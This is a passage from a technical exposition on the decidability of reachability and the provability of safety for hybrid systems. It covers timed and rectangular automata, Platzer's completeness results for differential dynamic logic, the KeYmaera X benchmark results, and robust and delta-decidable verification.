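| Initialized rectangular automata | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Clocks and one stopwatch | Undecidable |
| Piecewise-constant motion in two dimensions | Decidable |
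| Piecewise-constant motion in three or more dimensions | Undecidable |
| Piecewise affine map in one dimension | Open |
| Piecewise affine map in two dimensions | Undecidable |
| Linear differential equation, target a single point | Decidable in polynomial time |
| Linear differential equation, target a hyperplane | Open |
| Polynomial differential equation, target a set | Undecidable |

Without z, the automaton in the proof would be a timed automaton, in which every variable is a clock. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that reachability is decidable for timed automata, using what *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) and the rest of the literature call the region construction. If an automaton has one clock and compares it only with 0, 1 and 2, it makes no difference whether the clock shows 0.3 or 0.4. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, because it determines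 which clock will reach a whole number first. Two states belong to the same region if they agree on the whole-number parts up to 2, on which clocks show exact whole numbers, and on this order. The same sequences of jumps are then possible from both. There are only finitely many regions, so an algorithm can search them all. For the same reason, the clocks cannot store a counter of unlimited size.

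The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but a search needs to store only its current position, so its memory use grows polynomially. This reachability problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and is among the hardest in that class. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Rectangular automata are more general, because a variable's rate can lie anywhere in an interval. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. A rectangular automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's rate interval also resets the variable to a value that does not depend on the old one. Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata in which no jump compares two variables.

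Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata because they can be translated into timed automata. A variable that rises from zero at rate 3 until it reaches 6 behaves like a clock that runs until it reaches 2. If the rate lies in an interval, one clock can track the variable's lowest possible value and another its highest. Henzinger and colleagues use this method to turn an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The conversion factor between a variable and its clock changes whenever the rate does, but the variable is reset at that moment, so its old value does not need to be converted.

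In the counter-machine proof, z violates this condition. It carries the value x from a mode with rate 1 into a mode with rate 2, and the change of rate produces the halving. Henzinger and colleagues proved that any two different rates suffice. In particular, reachability is undecidable for systems with clocks and a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still. An engineer might use a stopwatch to measure the total time a burner has been on. An earlier proof needed three stopwatches.

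To double x with a stopwatch, the automaton copies c into z during one round. In the next round, z is paused until c reaches 2, then runs for the remaining x seconds, which brings it to 2x. A third round copies the result back to c. Halving is harder because a stopwatch can only add time. The automaton therefore guesses a number, doubles it, and checks that the result equals c. The check is a single jump that resets both clocks and is possible only if they reach 2 together. A run with a wrong guess gets stuck, but this doesn't affect the answer because reachability only requires that some run reaches the target.

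Allowing comparisons between variables has the same effect, even if each variable's rate never changes. Given a clock and a variable with rate 2, the automaton can use whichever has the required rate and copy its value to the other when the required rate changes. To copy a value, it resets the second variable at a guessed moment and later checks that the two are equal.

### Few dimensions

Limiting the number of variables helps less than one might expect. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems whose space is divided into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and whose velocity is constant in each. A marble would move this way on a tiled floor if each tile pushed it in one fixed direction. The path of such a system is an unbroken chain of straight segments.

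Reachability for these systems is decidable in two dimensions. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) traces the argument to Jordan's theorem that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A system's path cannot cross itself, because the direction of motion at each point is fixed. After one turn, the path is confined to one side of its own track, so it must eventually either repeat itself or spiral steadily inwards or outwards. An algorithm can calculate where such a spiral leads. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under one another, and the system can simulate a Turing machine, which makes reachability undecidable.

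If jumps are allowed, reachability is undecidable even in two dimensions. A piecewise affine map divides the plane into regions and moves the points in each region by a different formula, such as x/2 + 3. The counter encoding shows why reachability is undecidable for these maps. Let the point (2i + 2⁻ᶜ, 2⁻ᴰ) mean that line i comes next and the counters are C and D. If line i adds 1 to C and continues at line j, the map sends (x, y) to (2j + (x − 2i)/2, y). To test whether C is zero, the map splits the strip for line i at x = 2i + 3/4 and sends the two parts to different strips.

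Nobody knows whether reachability is decidable for one-dimensional piecewise affine maps, even those with just two pieces, as *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes. A single number could hold both counters as 2⁻ᶜ3⁻ᴰ, but the values with C = 0 and those with C > 0 alternate endlessly near zero, so no finite set of intervals separates them. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) gives an algorithm for two-piece maps that never send two points to the same place. In *Widening the boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid systems*, Asarin and Schneider found two-dimensional hybrid systems with differential equations whose reachability problem is exactly as hard as the one for one-dimensional piecewise affine maps.

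### Linear systems

Control engineers often use linear models, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables, written x′ = Ax in matrix notation. With no jumps and no outside influence, such a model follows a single path from each starting state. According to Dantam and Pouly (2021), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether this path ever passes through a given point. Roughly, each variable gives an equation for the same unknown time, and together these equations leave few times to check.

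Safety questions rarely concern a single point, though. The region past a stop sign, for example, is a half-space, and its boundary is a hyperplane, a set described by one linear equation. Reaching the hyperplane therefore gives only one equation for the unknown time, and whether an algorithm can always decide if that equation has a solution is an open problem. The discrete-time version, the Skolem problem, is to decide whether a sequence contains a zero when each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence with d = 2. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) explains why this is equivalent to deciding whether a linear system hits a hyperplane. Algorithms exist for d up to 4, but none is known for d = 5.

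Outside some degenerate cases, such a sequence is either zero throughout or has only finitely many zeros. But as *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) points out, the proof of this gives no way to compute the zeros, so it doesn't tell us when a search for them can stop. Deciding whether a sequence stays positive, which corresponds to a half-space, is at least as hard. In November 2026, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still described the Skolem problem as open after almost 90 years. However, *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality* (2026) mentions a recent proof by Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell that the problem is decidable if Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true.

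In continuous time, the problem remains difficult even with a time limit. *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (2015) traces the difficulty to paths that touch the hyperplane without crossing it. A calculation with finite precision can detect a crossing by a change of sign, but it cannot distinguish a touch from a near miss. The car that came to rest exactly at the stop sign was an example of a touch. Its motion was polynomial, so algebra gave the exact answer, but linear systems in general involve exponentials and sines. The time-limited problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function, is true.

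Dantam and Pouly also allow an input with a limited range, such as a throttle. They found algorithms for several special cases, including a car on a straight road that has to reach a given position and speed and may change its acceleration at any instant. For other cases they had to assume Schanuel's conjecture. A small change to a system can make a large difference because Tarski's theorem does not cover powers such as t^√2, which appears in the edge of the reachable set when two variables decay at rates 1 and √2. For the general problem with limited inputs, they knew of neither an algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

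Suppose that software updates a pair of variables at each step by applying one of several 2 × 2 matrices. If some product of these matrices is zero, the corresponding sequence of choices sends every starting state to zero. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that no algorithm decides whether such a product exists.

### Where realistic control models fall

The stop-sign car lies outside the decidable classes for two reasons. The model is not rectangular, because the car's position changes at rate v, which is itself a variable. It is also not initialized, because pressing the brake changes the rate of v from A to −b but leaves the value of v as it was, just as z kept its value when its rate changed. In an initialized model, the car would have to jump to an unrelated speed at every change of pedal, which an object with momentum cannot do.

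The safety statement for the car also covers all values of A, b, m and ε. Such symbolic parameters can make reachability undecidable even for timed automata. Miller's *Decidability and Complexity Results for Timed Automata and Semi-linear Hybrid Automata* proves that no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton with three clocks and one unknown constant τ can reach a given mode for some value of τ.

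Miller's proof stores a counter value n as the fractional part of nτ, and the automaton adds τ to a clock by waiting for τ seconds. If τ is 7/5, or 1.4, the numbers 0 to 4 become 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, but 5 becomes 0 again, so the counter overflows. Values of τ with larger denominators allow larger counters. A machine that halts uses only counters of limited size, so a machine halts exactly when the simulation can reach the end without an overflow for some value of τ. With a single clock the problem is decidable, because only the order of the constants matters.

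Rectangular automata are easier to analyse when the controller acts only at fixed ticks, and Doyen and colleagues list discrete-time control among the decidable problems. The counter encoding fails there because its resets have to happen at ever finer fractions of a second. But a car with acceleration a moves from (x, v) to (x + εv + aε²/2, v + εa) between one tick and the next. If the controller picks a by comparing x and v with straight-line thresholds, each cycle is a piecewise affine map in two variables, and reachability for that class is undecidable. The difficulty arises only when the number of cycles is unbounded, because for any fixed number one can write out the whole run as a formula of real arithmetic and apply Tarski's algorithm.

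Reachability can be undecidable for nonlinear motion even without a controller. Dantam and Pouly report that, for systems of polynomial differential equations without jumps, no algorithm decides whether a path from a given point ever enters a given set.

Undecidability applies to hybrid systems as a class, so an individual system can still be proved safe, as the stop-sign car was with three finite checks. But a tool that must always return an answer has to restrict its inputs. The method in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) replaces unsafe actions while a system runs. Every replacement depends on a reachability question, so the method accepts only timed automata, initialized rectangular automata and, with a time limit, automata whose variables each move in one direction.

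An engineer can also replace a realistic model with a decidable one. Henzinger and colleagues note that initialized rectangular automata can approximate much more general systems as closely as desired. For example, one could divide the car's speeds into bands and, in the band from 9 to 11 metres per second, let the position grow at any rate between 9 and 11. If the approximation includes every run of the real system and is safe, the real system is safe too. If the approximation is unsafe, the real car may be unable to make the bad run, and narrower bands may remove it, though they add modes. But for some safe systems no bands are narrow enough. Otherwise an algorithm could confirm the safety of any safe system by trying narrower and narrower bands, and safety would be semi-decidable, which it is not.

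## Why no proof system can prove every true statement about hybrid systems

First-order logic is undecidable, but it has a complete proof system, so a machine can list exactly its valid formulas. No algorithm can do this for dL, so every sound proof system whose proofs a machine can list leaves some valid dL formulas unproved.

The counter machines already imply this, because if a sound system could prove every true safety statement, listing its proofs would semi-decide safety, which no algorithm can do. In 2008 Platzer used a different argument to locate the difficulty more precisely. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) derives the result in a few lines from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Either loops or differential equations alone are enough to make every proof system incomplete.

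### Two ways to define the natural numbers

Gödel proved in 1931 that no sound proof system that a machine can run proves every true statement about the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. Tarski's algorithm decides all such statements about the real numbers. The two theorems are compatible only because no formula of real arithmetic is true for exactly the natural numbers. Quantifier elimination reduces any formula about a single real number n to finitely many polynomial comparisons. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many zeros, so the formula is true on finitely many intervals and isolated points. It therefore can't define the natural numbers, which are infinitely many isolated points.

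One short loop is enough to define them in dL:

```
nat(n)  ≡  ⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)∗⟩ x = n
```

The formula means that some run that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 ends at n. It is true for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and false for 2.5 and −1. With its help, dL can express statements of number theory, for example that no fraction p/q squares to 2:

```
∀p ∀q ( nat(p) ∧ nat(q) ∧ q > 0  →  p² ≠ 2q² )
```

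Without the two nat conditions, this would be false, because p could be √2 and q could be 1. A program can translate every statement about natural numbers in the same way.

A differential equation can replace the loop:

```
wave(n)  ≡  ∃s ∃c ∃τ ( s = 0 ∧ c = 1 ∧ τ = 0 ∧ ⟨s′ = c, c′ = −s, τ′ = 1⟩ (s = 0 ∧ τ = n) )
```

The solution is s = sin τ and c = cos τ, where τ is a clock. A weight on a frictionless spring moves like this, and s is zero whenever the weight passes its rest position, at times 0, π, 2π, 3π and so on. The formula therefore defines an evenly spaced copy of the natural numbers. Addition works on this copy unchanged, because 2π + 3π = 5π, but 2π times 3π is 6π² instead of 6π, so the formula for products divides by π. dL can define π as the smallest positive number that satisfies wave.

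The condition c = 1 is easy to forget. Without it, s and c can both start at zero and stay there, which makes the formula true for every n ≥ 0. In his lecture slides *Complete Axiomatization of Differential Dynamic Logic*, Platzer shows a version without the condition and asks what is missing.

### Gödel's theorem applied to each fragment

Suppose someone had a sound and complete proof system for the loops alone, or for the differential equations alone. A machine could then translate each statement of number theory into dL, list the proofs, and so list all the truths about natural numbers. Gödel's theorem excludes this. Neither fragment has such a system, and dL, which contains both, has none either. (The requirement that a machine can run the system matters. Declaring every valid formula an axiom gives a sound and complete system, but nobody could tell which formulas are axioms.)

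For any sound proof system, there is a true statement that it cannot prove. Let G be a program that lists all the system's proofs and halts if it finds a proof of the statement "G never halts". A standard trick lets a program refer to its own text. The construction with clocks turns G into a hybrid automaton, and dL can express the statement as a safety claim about that automaton. If G halted, the system would have proved a false statement. The system is sound, so G runs forever and the automaton is safe. The system contains no proof of this, because G would have found the proof and halted.

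This argument proves that the automaton is safe, but it assumes that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself. Adding the missing statement as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a new listing program and therefore a new G.

The full language of dL can express much more than number theory. The binary digits of a real number can encode a set of natural numbers, so quantifying over the reals can serve as quantifying over such sets. *Some new results on decidability for elementary algebra and geometry* (2009) proves that any extension of real arithmetic that can define the natural numbers is at least as hard as second-order arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers and sets of them. Even a machine given every truth of ordinary number theory could not list the valid formulas of dL. *Ordered Fields/Countable DST//PD/Large Cardinals*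 notes that the sets that become definable are the projective sets of set theory. The standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether all projective sets have a well-defined length or volume. Formulas of this kind nest quantifiers more deeply than any claim about a car does.

### Completeness with the help of an oracle

A proof system might fail to prove some true statements because its designers forgot a rule, or because no system can prove them all. Logicians distinguish these cases by asking what the system could prove with an oracle, an imaginary source of every truth in some smaller language. Stephen Cook introduced this test for ordinary programs in 1978, using an oracle for truths about the program's data, typically whole numbers. A system that passes the test has all the rules it needs for programs and lacks only facts about the data.

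Platzer points out that Cook's test does not carry over to hybrid systems. Their data are real numbers, and Tarski's algorithm can already decide every statement of first-order real arithmetic. A proof system that was complete with an oracle for those statements would therefore also be complete without it, which is impossible. The difficulty must come from how the numbers change, so the oracle has to supply truths about that too.

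Platzer chose the continuous fragment of dL as the smaller language. It consists of real arithmetic plus formulas of the form [x′ = f(x)]F, where F is pure arithmetic, and it has no loops, assignments or choices. If an oracle supplies every valid formula of this fragment, the rules of dL can prove every valid formula about hybrid systems.

Most of the proof consists of taking programs apart, as in the derivation of the stop-sign constraint. The hard case is the loop, which needs an invariant. A true safety statement always has at least one invariant that passes all three checks, namely the set of states from which no number of rounds leads to an unsafe state. But the obvious formula for this set, [α∗]safe, contains the loop that the proof is supposed to remove.

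Platzer removes the loop with an encoding. A run of the loop is a list of states, and the length of the list is unknown. A single real number can store such a list, much as 0.123 and 0.456 fit into 0.142536 if their digits alternate. A formula can use the zeros of the sine wave to count rounds and pick out digits. The statement "some run leads from here to an unsafe state" then becomes "there is a real number that encodes such a run", which needs differential equations but no loop.

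Every true safety statement therefore has an invariant that can be written down, but proving that the formula is an invariant requires the oracle to answer a question as hard as the original one. (For polynomial invariants, an algorithm can often do the check.) The theorem also shows that dL has all the rules it needs for loops, jumps and choices, and that every truth it misses depends on some unproved fact about differential equations. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) proves completeness for robust reachability without the oracle.

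### The circle and Euler's method

In 2012, Platzer settled an open question by proving that an oracle for the discrete fragment, which has loops and assignments but no differential equations, is also sufficient. The proof uses Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. It replaces continuous motion with a loop of short steps, each lasting h seconds, and keeps the rates of change fixed during each step. The loop, (x := x + h·f(x))∗, is an ordinary program, but its runs only approximate the true motion, so a property can hold for the approximation and fail for the true motion, or the reverse.

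Platzer's example is the system x′ = y, y′ = −x. The quantity x² + y² changes at rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so a point circles the origin at a constant distance. If it starts in the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, it stays there. An Euler step moves the point from (x, y) to (x + hy, y − hx), and its new squared distance from the origin is

```
(x + hy)² + (y − hx)²  =  (1 + h²)(x² + y²)
```

Every step from the edge of the disc therefore leaves the disc, however small h is. The table shows x² + y² for a point that starts at (1, 0), where one lap takes about 6.28 seconds:

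| Step h (s) | After one lap | After ten laps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.55 | about 4 million |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 517 |
| 0.01 | 1.065 | 1.87 |
| 0.001 | 1.006 | 1.065 |
| True motion | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that relied on Euler's method would thus reject a true statement. It would also accept the false claim that a point starting at (1, 0) is strictly outside the unit circle whenever x ≤ 0. The real point stays exactly on the circle, but every Euler run satisfies the claim, whatever the step size.

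Platzer's axiom deals with both errors by adding a margin and a time limit. It applies to conditions that exclude their boundary, such as x² + y² < 1.1. The true motion always satisfies such a condition F exactly when, for every time limit t, there are a margin ε and a step size h₀ such that every Euler run with steps shorter than h₀ stays at least ε away from every point that violates F until time t.

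The margin rules out the false claim about the circle, because Euler runs get arbitrarily close to the circle as h shrinks. The time limit has to be fixed before the step size, because the error grows with time. A step of 0.015 seconds is short enough to keep a run that starts at (1, 0) below x² + y² = 1.1 for one lap. Ten laps need a step of 0.0015 seconds, and no step size works forever. A proof has to cover all time limits t, so its step size must depend on t.

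A classical error bound guarantees that a suitable h₀ exists whenever the true motion satisfies F. For a fixed time, the error is at most a constant times h, though the constant can grow exponentially with the time. For one lap with h = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 2.7, whereas the actual error is about 0.03. This gap doesn't affect the completeness theorem, which only requires that some h₀ exists, but a tool that relied on the bound would take far more steps than it needed.

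The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 includes its boundary, so the axiom does not apply to it directly. However, a point lies in this disc exactly when it lies in every slightly larger disc x² + y² < 1 + δ. The axiom can handle each larger disc, with a step size that depends on δ as well as t, and one proof for arbitrary δ > 0 settles the original claim. (In practice nobody would prove it this way, because the calculation 2xy − 2xy = 0 is already a proof.)

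With this axiom added, dL can prove every valid formula from the truths of its discrete fragment. Platzer's proof builds on the earlier theorem. It first reduces a hybrid statement to statements about differential equations, then turns each of those into a statement about Euler loops.

### What "hybrid = continuous = discrete" means

*Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) summarizes the two theorems as "hybrid = continuous = discrete". Hybrid systems have two independent sources of undecidability. Their programs can simulate Turing machines, and their differential equations can produce periodic functions such as the sine. The theorems show that combining the two parts is no harder than handling either one alone, since complete knowledge of either part would be enough to prove everything that is true of hybrid systems.

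The oracle would even be enough to decide every statement in which quantifiers bind all the variables. Such a statement is either true in every state or false in every state, so either it or its negation is valid. A machine with access to the oracle could search for a proof of each in parallel until it found one.

The equation is about whole languages and implies little about any particular system. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, which are hybrid systems, but undecidable for polynomial differential equations without any jumps. The translations also turn the safety of a hybrid program into a formula with layers of quantifiers, rather than into the safety of one differential equation or one ordinary program. The Euler axiom alone adds four quantifiers, for t, ε, h₀ and h.

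The theorems do not provide the missing facts either. One can reduce hybrid statements to continuous ones, continuous ones to discrete ones, and discrete ones back to continuous ones without ever proving anything. Platzer warns about this circle and concludes that somebody has to break it by finding a way to handle one of the fragments, even if only approximately. The reductions are constructive, so a program could carry them out. The proofs give upper but not lower bounds on how complicated the results become, and Platzer leaves open how efficient a translation could be.

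The equation is useful in practice because methods for one side carry over to the other. Induction, the main technique for loops, has a counterpart for differential equations called the differential invariant. One example is the argument that v² + 2bx stays constant under braking. Platzer introduced this technique in 2008, and the later theorem implies that something like it had to exist.

### When a prover fails

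If KeYmaera X fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false, it may be true but unprovable, or it may have a proof that the search did not find. Running the search longer does not reliably distinguish these cases, because no algorithm can calculate, for every statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof that holds whenever the statement is provable. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. If a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does, so one could search for a proof up to the limit and conclude that the program never halts if the search finds none.

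False statements are common while a design is still changing, and a failed proof often shows what is wrong with them. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer tries to prove that a car in front of a stop sign will not pass it if it brakes:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ m  →  [a := −b; {x′ = v, v′ = a}] x ≤ m
```

The rules of dL remove the program and leave the claim that v ≥ 0 and x ≤ m imply v² ≤ 2b(m − x). This claim is false for a fast car close to the sign. The inequality v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is the assumption missing from the original statement.

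In this example each rule replaces a formula with an equivalent one, so if the formula left at the end is false, the original statement is false too. We can't conclude this when the program has a loop, because the proof then depends on an invariant that somebody chose. For example, the stop-sign car is safe, but a proof that uses x ≤ m as the invariant fails, and the user learns only that the invariant was wrong.

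Researchers can measure how often a search misses an existing proof. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual friendly competition in which KeYmaera X attempts the same statements without help, with hints such as loop invariants, and with a proof script written by a person. It had one minute for each statement, or five minutes in the case studies.

| Benchmark | Statements | Proved with script | Proved with hints | Proved automatically |
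|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small design examples | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The scripted and automatic columns show that at least 29 statements have proofs that the automatic search did not find. The results with hints are even clearer evidence that a failure can have nothing to do with the statement. The number of proofs with hints fell from 96 to 56 in a year, on the same 141 statements. Mitsch and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the newer version, which no longer falls back on full automation when a user's own instructions fail. Over the same year, the number of proofs found in automatic mode rose from 59 to 85.

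Even with a script, KeYmaera X failed to prove only one small design example, a progress claim, which asserts that a system does reach some state. HHLPy, another prover in the competition, verified 103 of the 141 nonlinear examples. Its users had not found a suitable invariant for most of the other 38. Other failures had simpler causes, such as statements that did not translate into HHLPy's input language. Mitsch and colleagues do not attribute any of the failures they explain to incompleteness.

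That doesn't prove that every true statement in the benchmarks is provable, because no general method can tell from a failed proof search that a statement is true but unprovable. But logicians constructed the known examples, such as the automaton for G, to produce unprovable truths. An engineer could encounter the same problem by building a controller whose safety depended on an unprovable fact of number theory. The usual obstacles in verification work are a missing assumption, an invariant nobody has found yet, and arithmetic that takes too long.

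## Whether tolerating small errors restores decidability

The counter-machine proof needs perfect timing, which suggests that undecidability might result from the models' infinite precision and disappear if they allowed for small errors. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) call this a folklore conjecture in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*. Some theorems support it and others count against it, but they are compatible because they allow for different kinds of error.

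### Errors in the timing of a run

Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin set out to refute the conjecture in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*. They describe a run by its events and when each happens. Two runs are close if they have the same events in the same order, at nearly the same times. A tube is a set of runs that contains, along with each run, all runs sufficiently close to it. In the robust version of the reachability problem, a mode is reachable only if a tube of runs leads there, so a single run that needs perfect timing is not enough.

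The original encoding fails this test because only one exactly timed run represents each halting computation. Henzinger and Raskin therefore store a counter as a range instead of an exact number. Two events follow a reference event after delays d₁ and d₂, with d₁ < d₂. If both delays are between 1/2 and 1, the counter is 0; if both are between 1/4 and 1/2, it is 1; and so on. To add 1, the automaton accepts any new pair of delays strictly between d₁/2 and d₂/2. Such a pair always exists because time is dense. From 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the automaton may go to 0.32 and 0.38, or any other pair between 0.3 and 0.4.

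All conditions in this automaton are strict inequalities, and the rates of its variables are constrained only to open intervals. Every run therefore tolerates some error. The automaton still reaches its final mode exactly when the counter machine halts, so reachability remains undecidable.

However, the tolerable error shrinks as the run gets longer, because each pair of delays must fit strictly inside a range set by the previous pair. The theorem requires each run to have some margin, but the margin can differ between runs. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish this from rounding all times to a fixed precision, which is known to make many such problems decidable.

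Random timing does not restore decidability either. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) adapts this kind of undecidability proof to systems whose delays follow continuous probability distributions. Although any single exactly timed run then has probability zero, no algorithm can even approximate the probability of reaching a target for all such systems.

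### Noise in the system itself

In Henzinger and Raskin's model, errors make a target harder to reach, since a run counts only if its neighbours succeed too. Engineers usually worry more about errors that push a safe system into a bad state. Asarin and Bouajjani model these by adding noise to the motion. In a system that moves in steps, the state may land anywhere within a distance ε of where it should. They call a system robust if the states it can reach at every noise level, however small, are the same as those reachable without noise.

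Suppose that x starts at 1 and halves at every step. If noise of at most ε is added at each step, x always stays above −2ε. The claim that x never falls to −0.1 is therefore robust, since it holds with noise of up to 0.05. The claim that x never falls to 0 is true without noise but is not robust, because any amount of noise can eventually push x to 0.

For robust systems of this kind, two searches running in parallel can decide reachability. The first simulates the system and halts if it finds the bad state. The second divides the state space into small cells and draws an arrow from cell A to cell B if some point in A moves into B. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to the bad state, the system is safe and the second search halts.

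A chain of arrows may correspond to no real run, because it can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another. But switching between these points moves the state by at most the width of the cell, so the chain is a possible run of the system with that much noise. So if the system is safe at some noise level, a grid of small enough cells has no bad chain. In the example, cells of width 0.05 are small enough to confirm that x never falls to −0.1. The method needs no limit on time or the number of steps, but it needs a bounded state space, because otherwise there would be infinitely many cells.

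Martin Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) gives a procedure for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that fails only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Ratschan's *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* extends the idea to a very general class of systems in continuous time. "Quasi-decidable" means that the algorithm terminates on every robust instance but may run forever on others. *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems*, by Zhikun She, proves that a method that uses successively finer abstractions also terminates whenever a system is robustly safe.

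Noise alone does not make reachability decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a state is reachable under arbitrarily small noise. However, a search can confirm that a state is unreachable under such noise, which is more useful for safety than confirming that a state is reachable, as a search can do without noise. The only safe systems whose safety the search cannot confirm are those that become unsafe at every noise level.

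Ratschan argues that well-designed systems are usually robust, and that the algorithm therefore terminates in the cases that matter. Whether a system is robust depends on what the noise may change. The stop-sign car with the most permissive constraint is not robust, because it can come to rest exactly at the sign, and slightly weaker brakes would carry it past. A margin of 10 centimetres would keep the car safe despite a small error in the brakes. But if noise may also shift the car's position a little at every jump, even a parked car can eventually move past the sign, whatever the margin. The proof by invariant works for the exact model without any margin.

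### Answers up to δ

Another approach is to require an answer every time but allow it to be slightly imprecise. In *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) consider formulas with any functions that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of most differential equations used in practice. Exact truth is undecidable for such formulas. They restore decidability by restricting every quantifier to a bounded interval and allowing the answer to be off by a chosen δ > 0.

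The weight on a spring from the previous section gives an example with one variable. Its position after t seconds is sin t, and the question is whether it rises above a height h within the first four seconds:

```
exact:      there is a t from 0 to 4 with  sin t − h > 0
weakened:   there is a t from 0 to 4 with  sin t − h > −δ
```

The algorithm returns "safe" only if the exact formula is false, and "δ-unsafe" only if the weakened formula is true. With δ = 0.1, the correct answers are:

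| h | Highest value of sin t − h | Rises above h? | Rises above h − 0.1? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | δ-unsafe |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Either |
| 1.05 | −0.05 | No | Yes | Either |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | No | No | Safe |

The algorithm calculates the maximum of sin t − h with an error below δ/4, here 0.025. It returns "safe" if the result is at most −δ/2, here −0.05, and "δ-unsafe" otherwise. For h = 1.05, the answer depends on rounding when δ = 0.1 but must be "safe" when δ = 0.01. For h = 1, where the weight just touches the limit, the algorithm returns "δ-unsafe" however small δ is, because a finite-precision calculation cannot distinguish touching the limit from narrowly missing it.

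The algorithm reduces longer formulas to a single number in the same way, replacing "and" with the smaller of two values, "or" with the larger, "there exists" with the maximum over an interval, and "for all" with the minimum over an interval.

The intervals have to be bounded because an unbounded variable can magnify an arbitrarily small difference. If x can be any number, then whether ax can exceed 1 depends on whether a is exactly zero. If x must be between 0 and 1,000, the answer is no for every a from 0 to 0.001. Even with bounded intervals, one cannot always tell in advance whether both answers are correct for a given formula. Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that if exact truth is undecidable for a class of formulas, then so is whether a given δ can affect the result.

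In *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) apply the method to hybrid systems in a tool called dReach. The user sets a bounded state space, a maximum number k of jumps, and a maximum time M that the system may spend in a mode before the next jump. Within these bounds, a "safe" answer is always correct. A "δ-unsafe" answer may be a false alarm, though they argue that engineers should treat a system as unsafe if a tiny disturbance can make it so.

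The experiments used values of δ between 0.001 and 0.01. Questions about a quadcopter with one to three jumps took 2 to 14 seconds, and one about a heart model with 23 jumps took 135 seconds. A model of cancer treatment took about six minutes with only two jumps, because its equations were harder. dReach did not finish in a reasonable time on one system with just three variables, which another tool handled efficiently.

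These limits are severe for a controller that makes frequent decisions. If every decision counts as a jump, 23 jumps at Autoware's default interval of 0.03 seconds cover about 0.7 seconds of driving. The errors also accumulate, because dReach weakens every part of the model. With δ equal to a millimetre, a parked car may shift by a millimetre at each jump and by another during the motion that follows. Over fifty decisions, or 1.5 seconds, these shifts could use up a 10-centimetre margin.

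An invariant would remove the limit on time. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) notes that solvers of this type can give similar guarantees when they check invariants. But the invariant J of the stop-sign car falls in the grey zone. If the car brakes on the edge of J, it stays exactly there, like the weight that just touches its limit. The algorithm from the spring example would therefore report a possible violation for every δ.

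### A logic of robust statements

Abou El Wafa and Platzer's 2026 theorem keeps the exact meaning of dL, without δ or any other explicit margin, but restricts which formulas one may write. Claims must use strict inequalities (< and >), and assumptions must use weak ones (≤ and ≥). This is because x > 0, when true, stays true after a sufficiently small change in x, whereas −x² ≥ x² is true only at x = 0.

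The rule also applies to programs. If the claim is that some run reaches a target, the program's tests and the conditions on its motion must also be strict. A controller therefore can't test whether x equals v, but it can test whether x lies between v − 0.1 and v + 0.1. Abou El Wafa and Platzer consider this a small loss in practice, since no controller can compare infinitely many decimal places.

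For the stop-sign car, a suitable statement is that the car can get to within a metre of the sign:

```
start  →  ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ (m − 1 < x  ∧  x < m)
```

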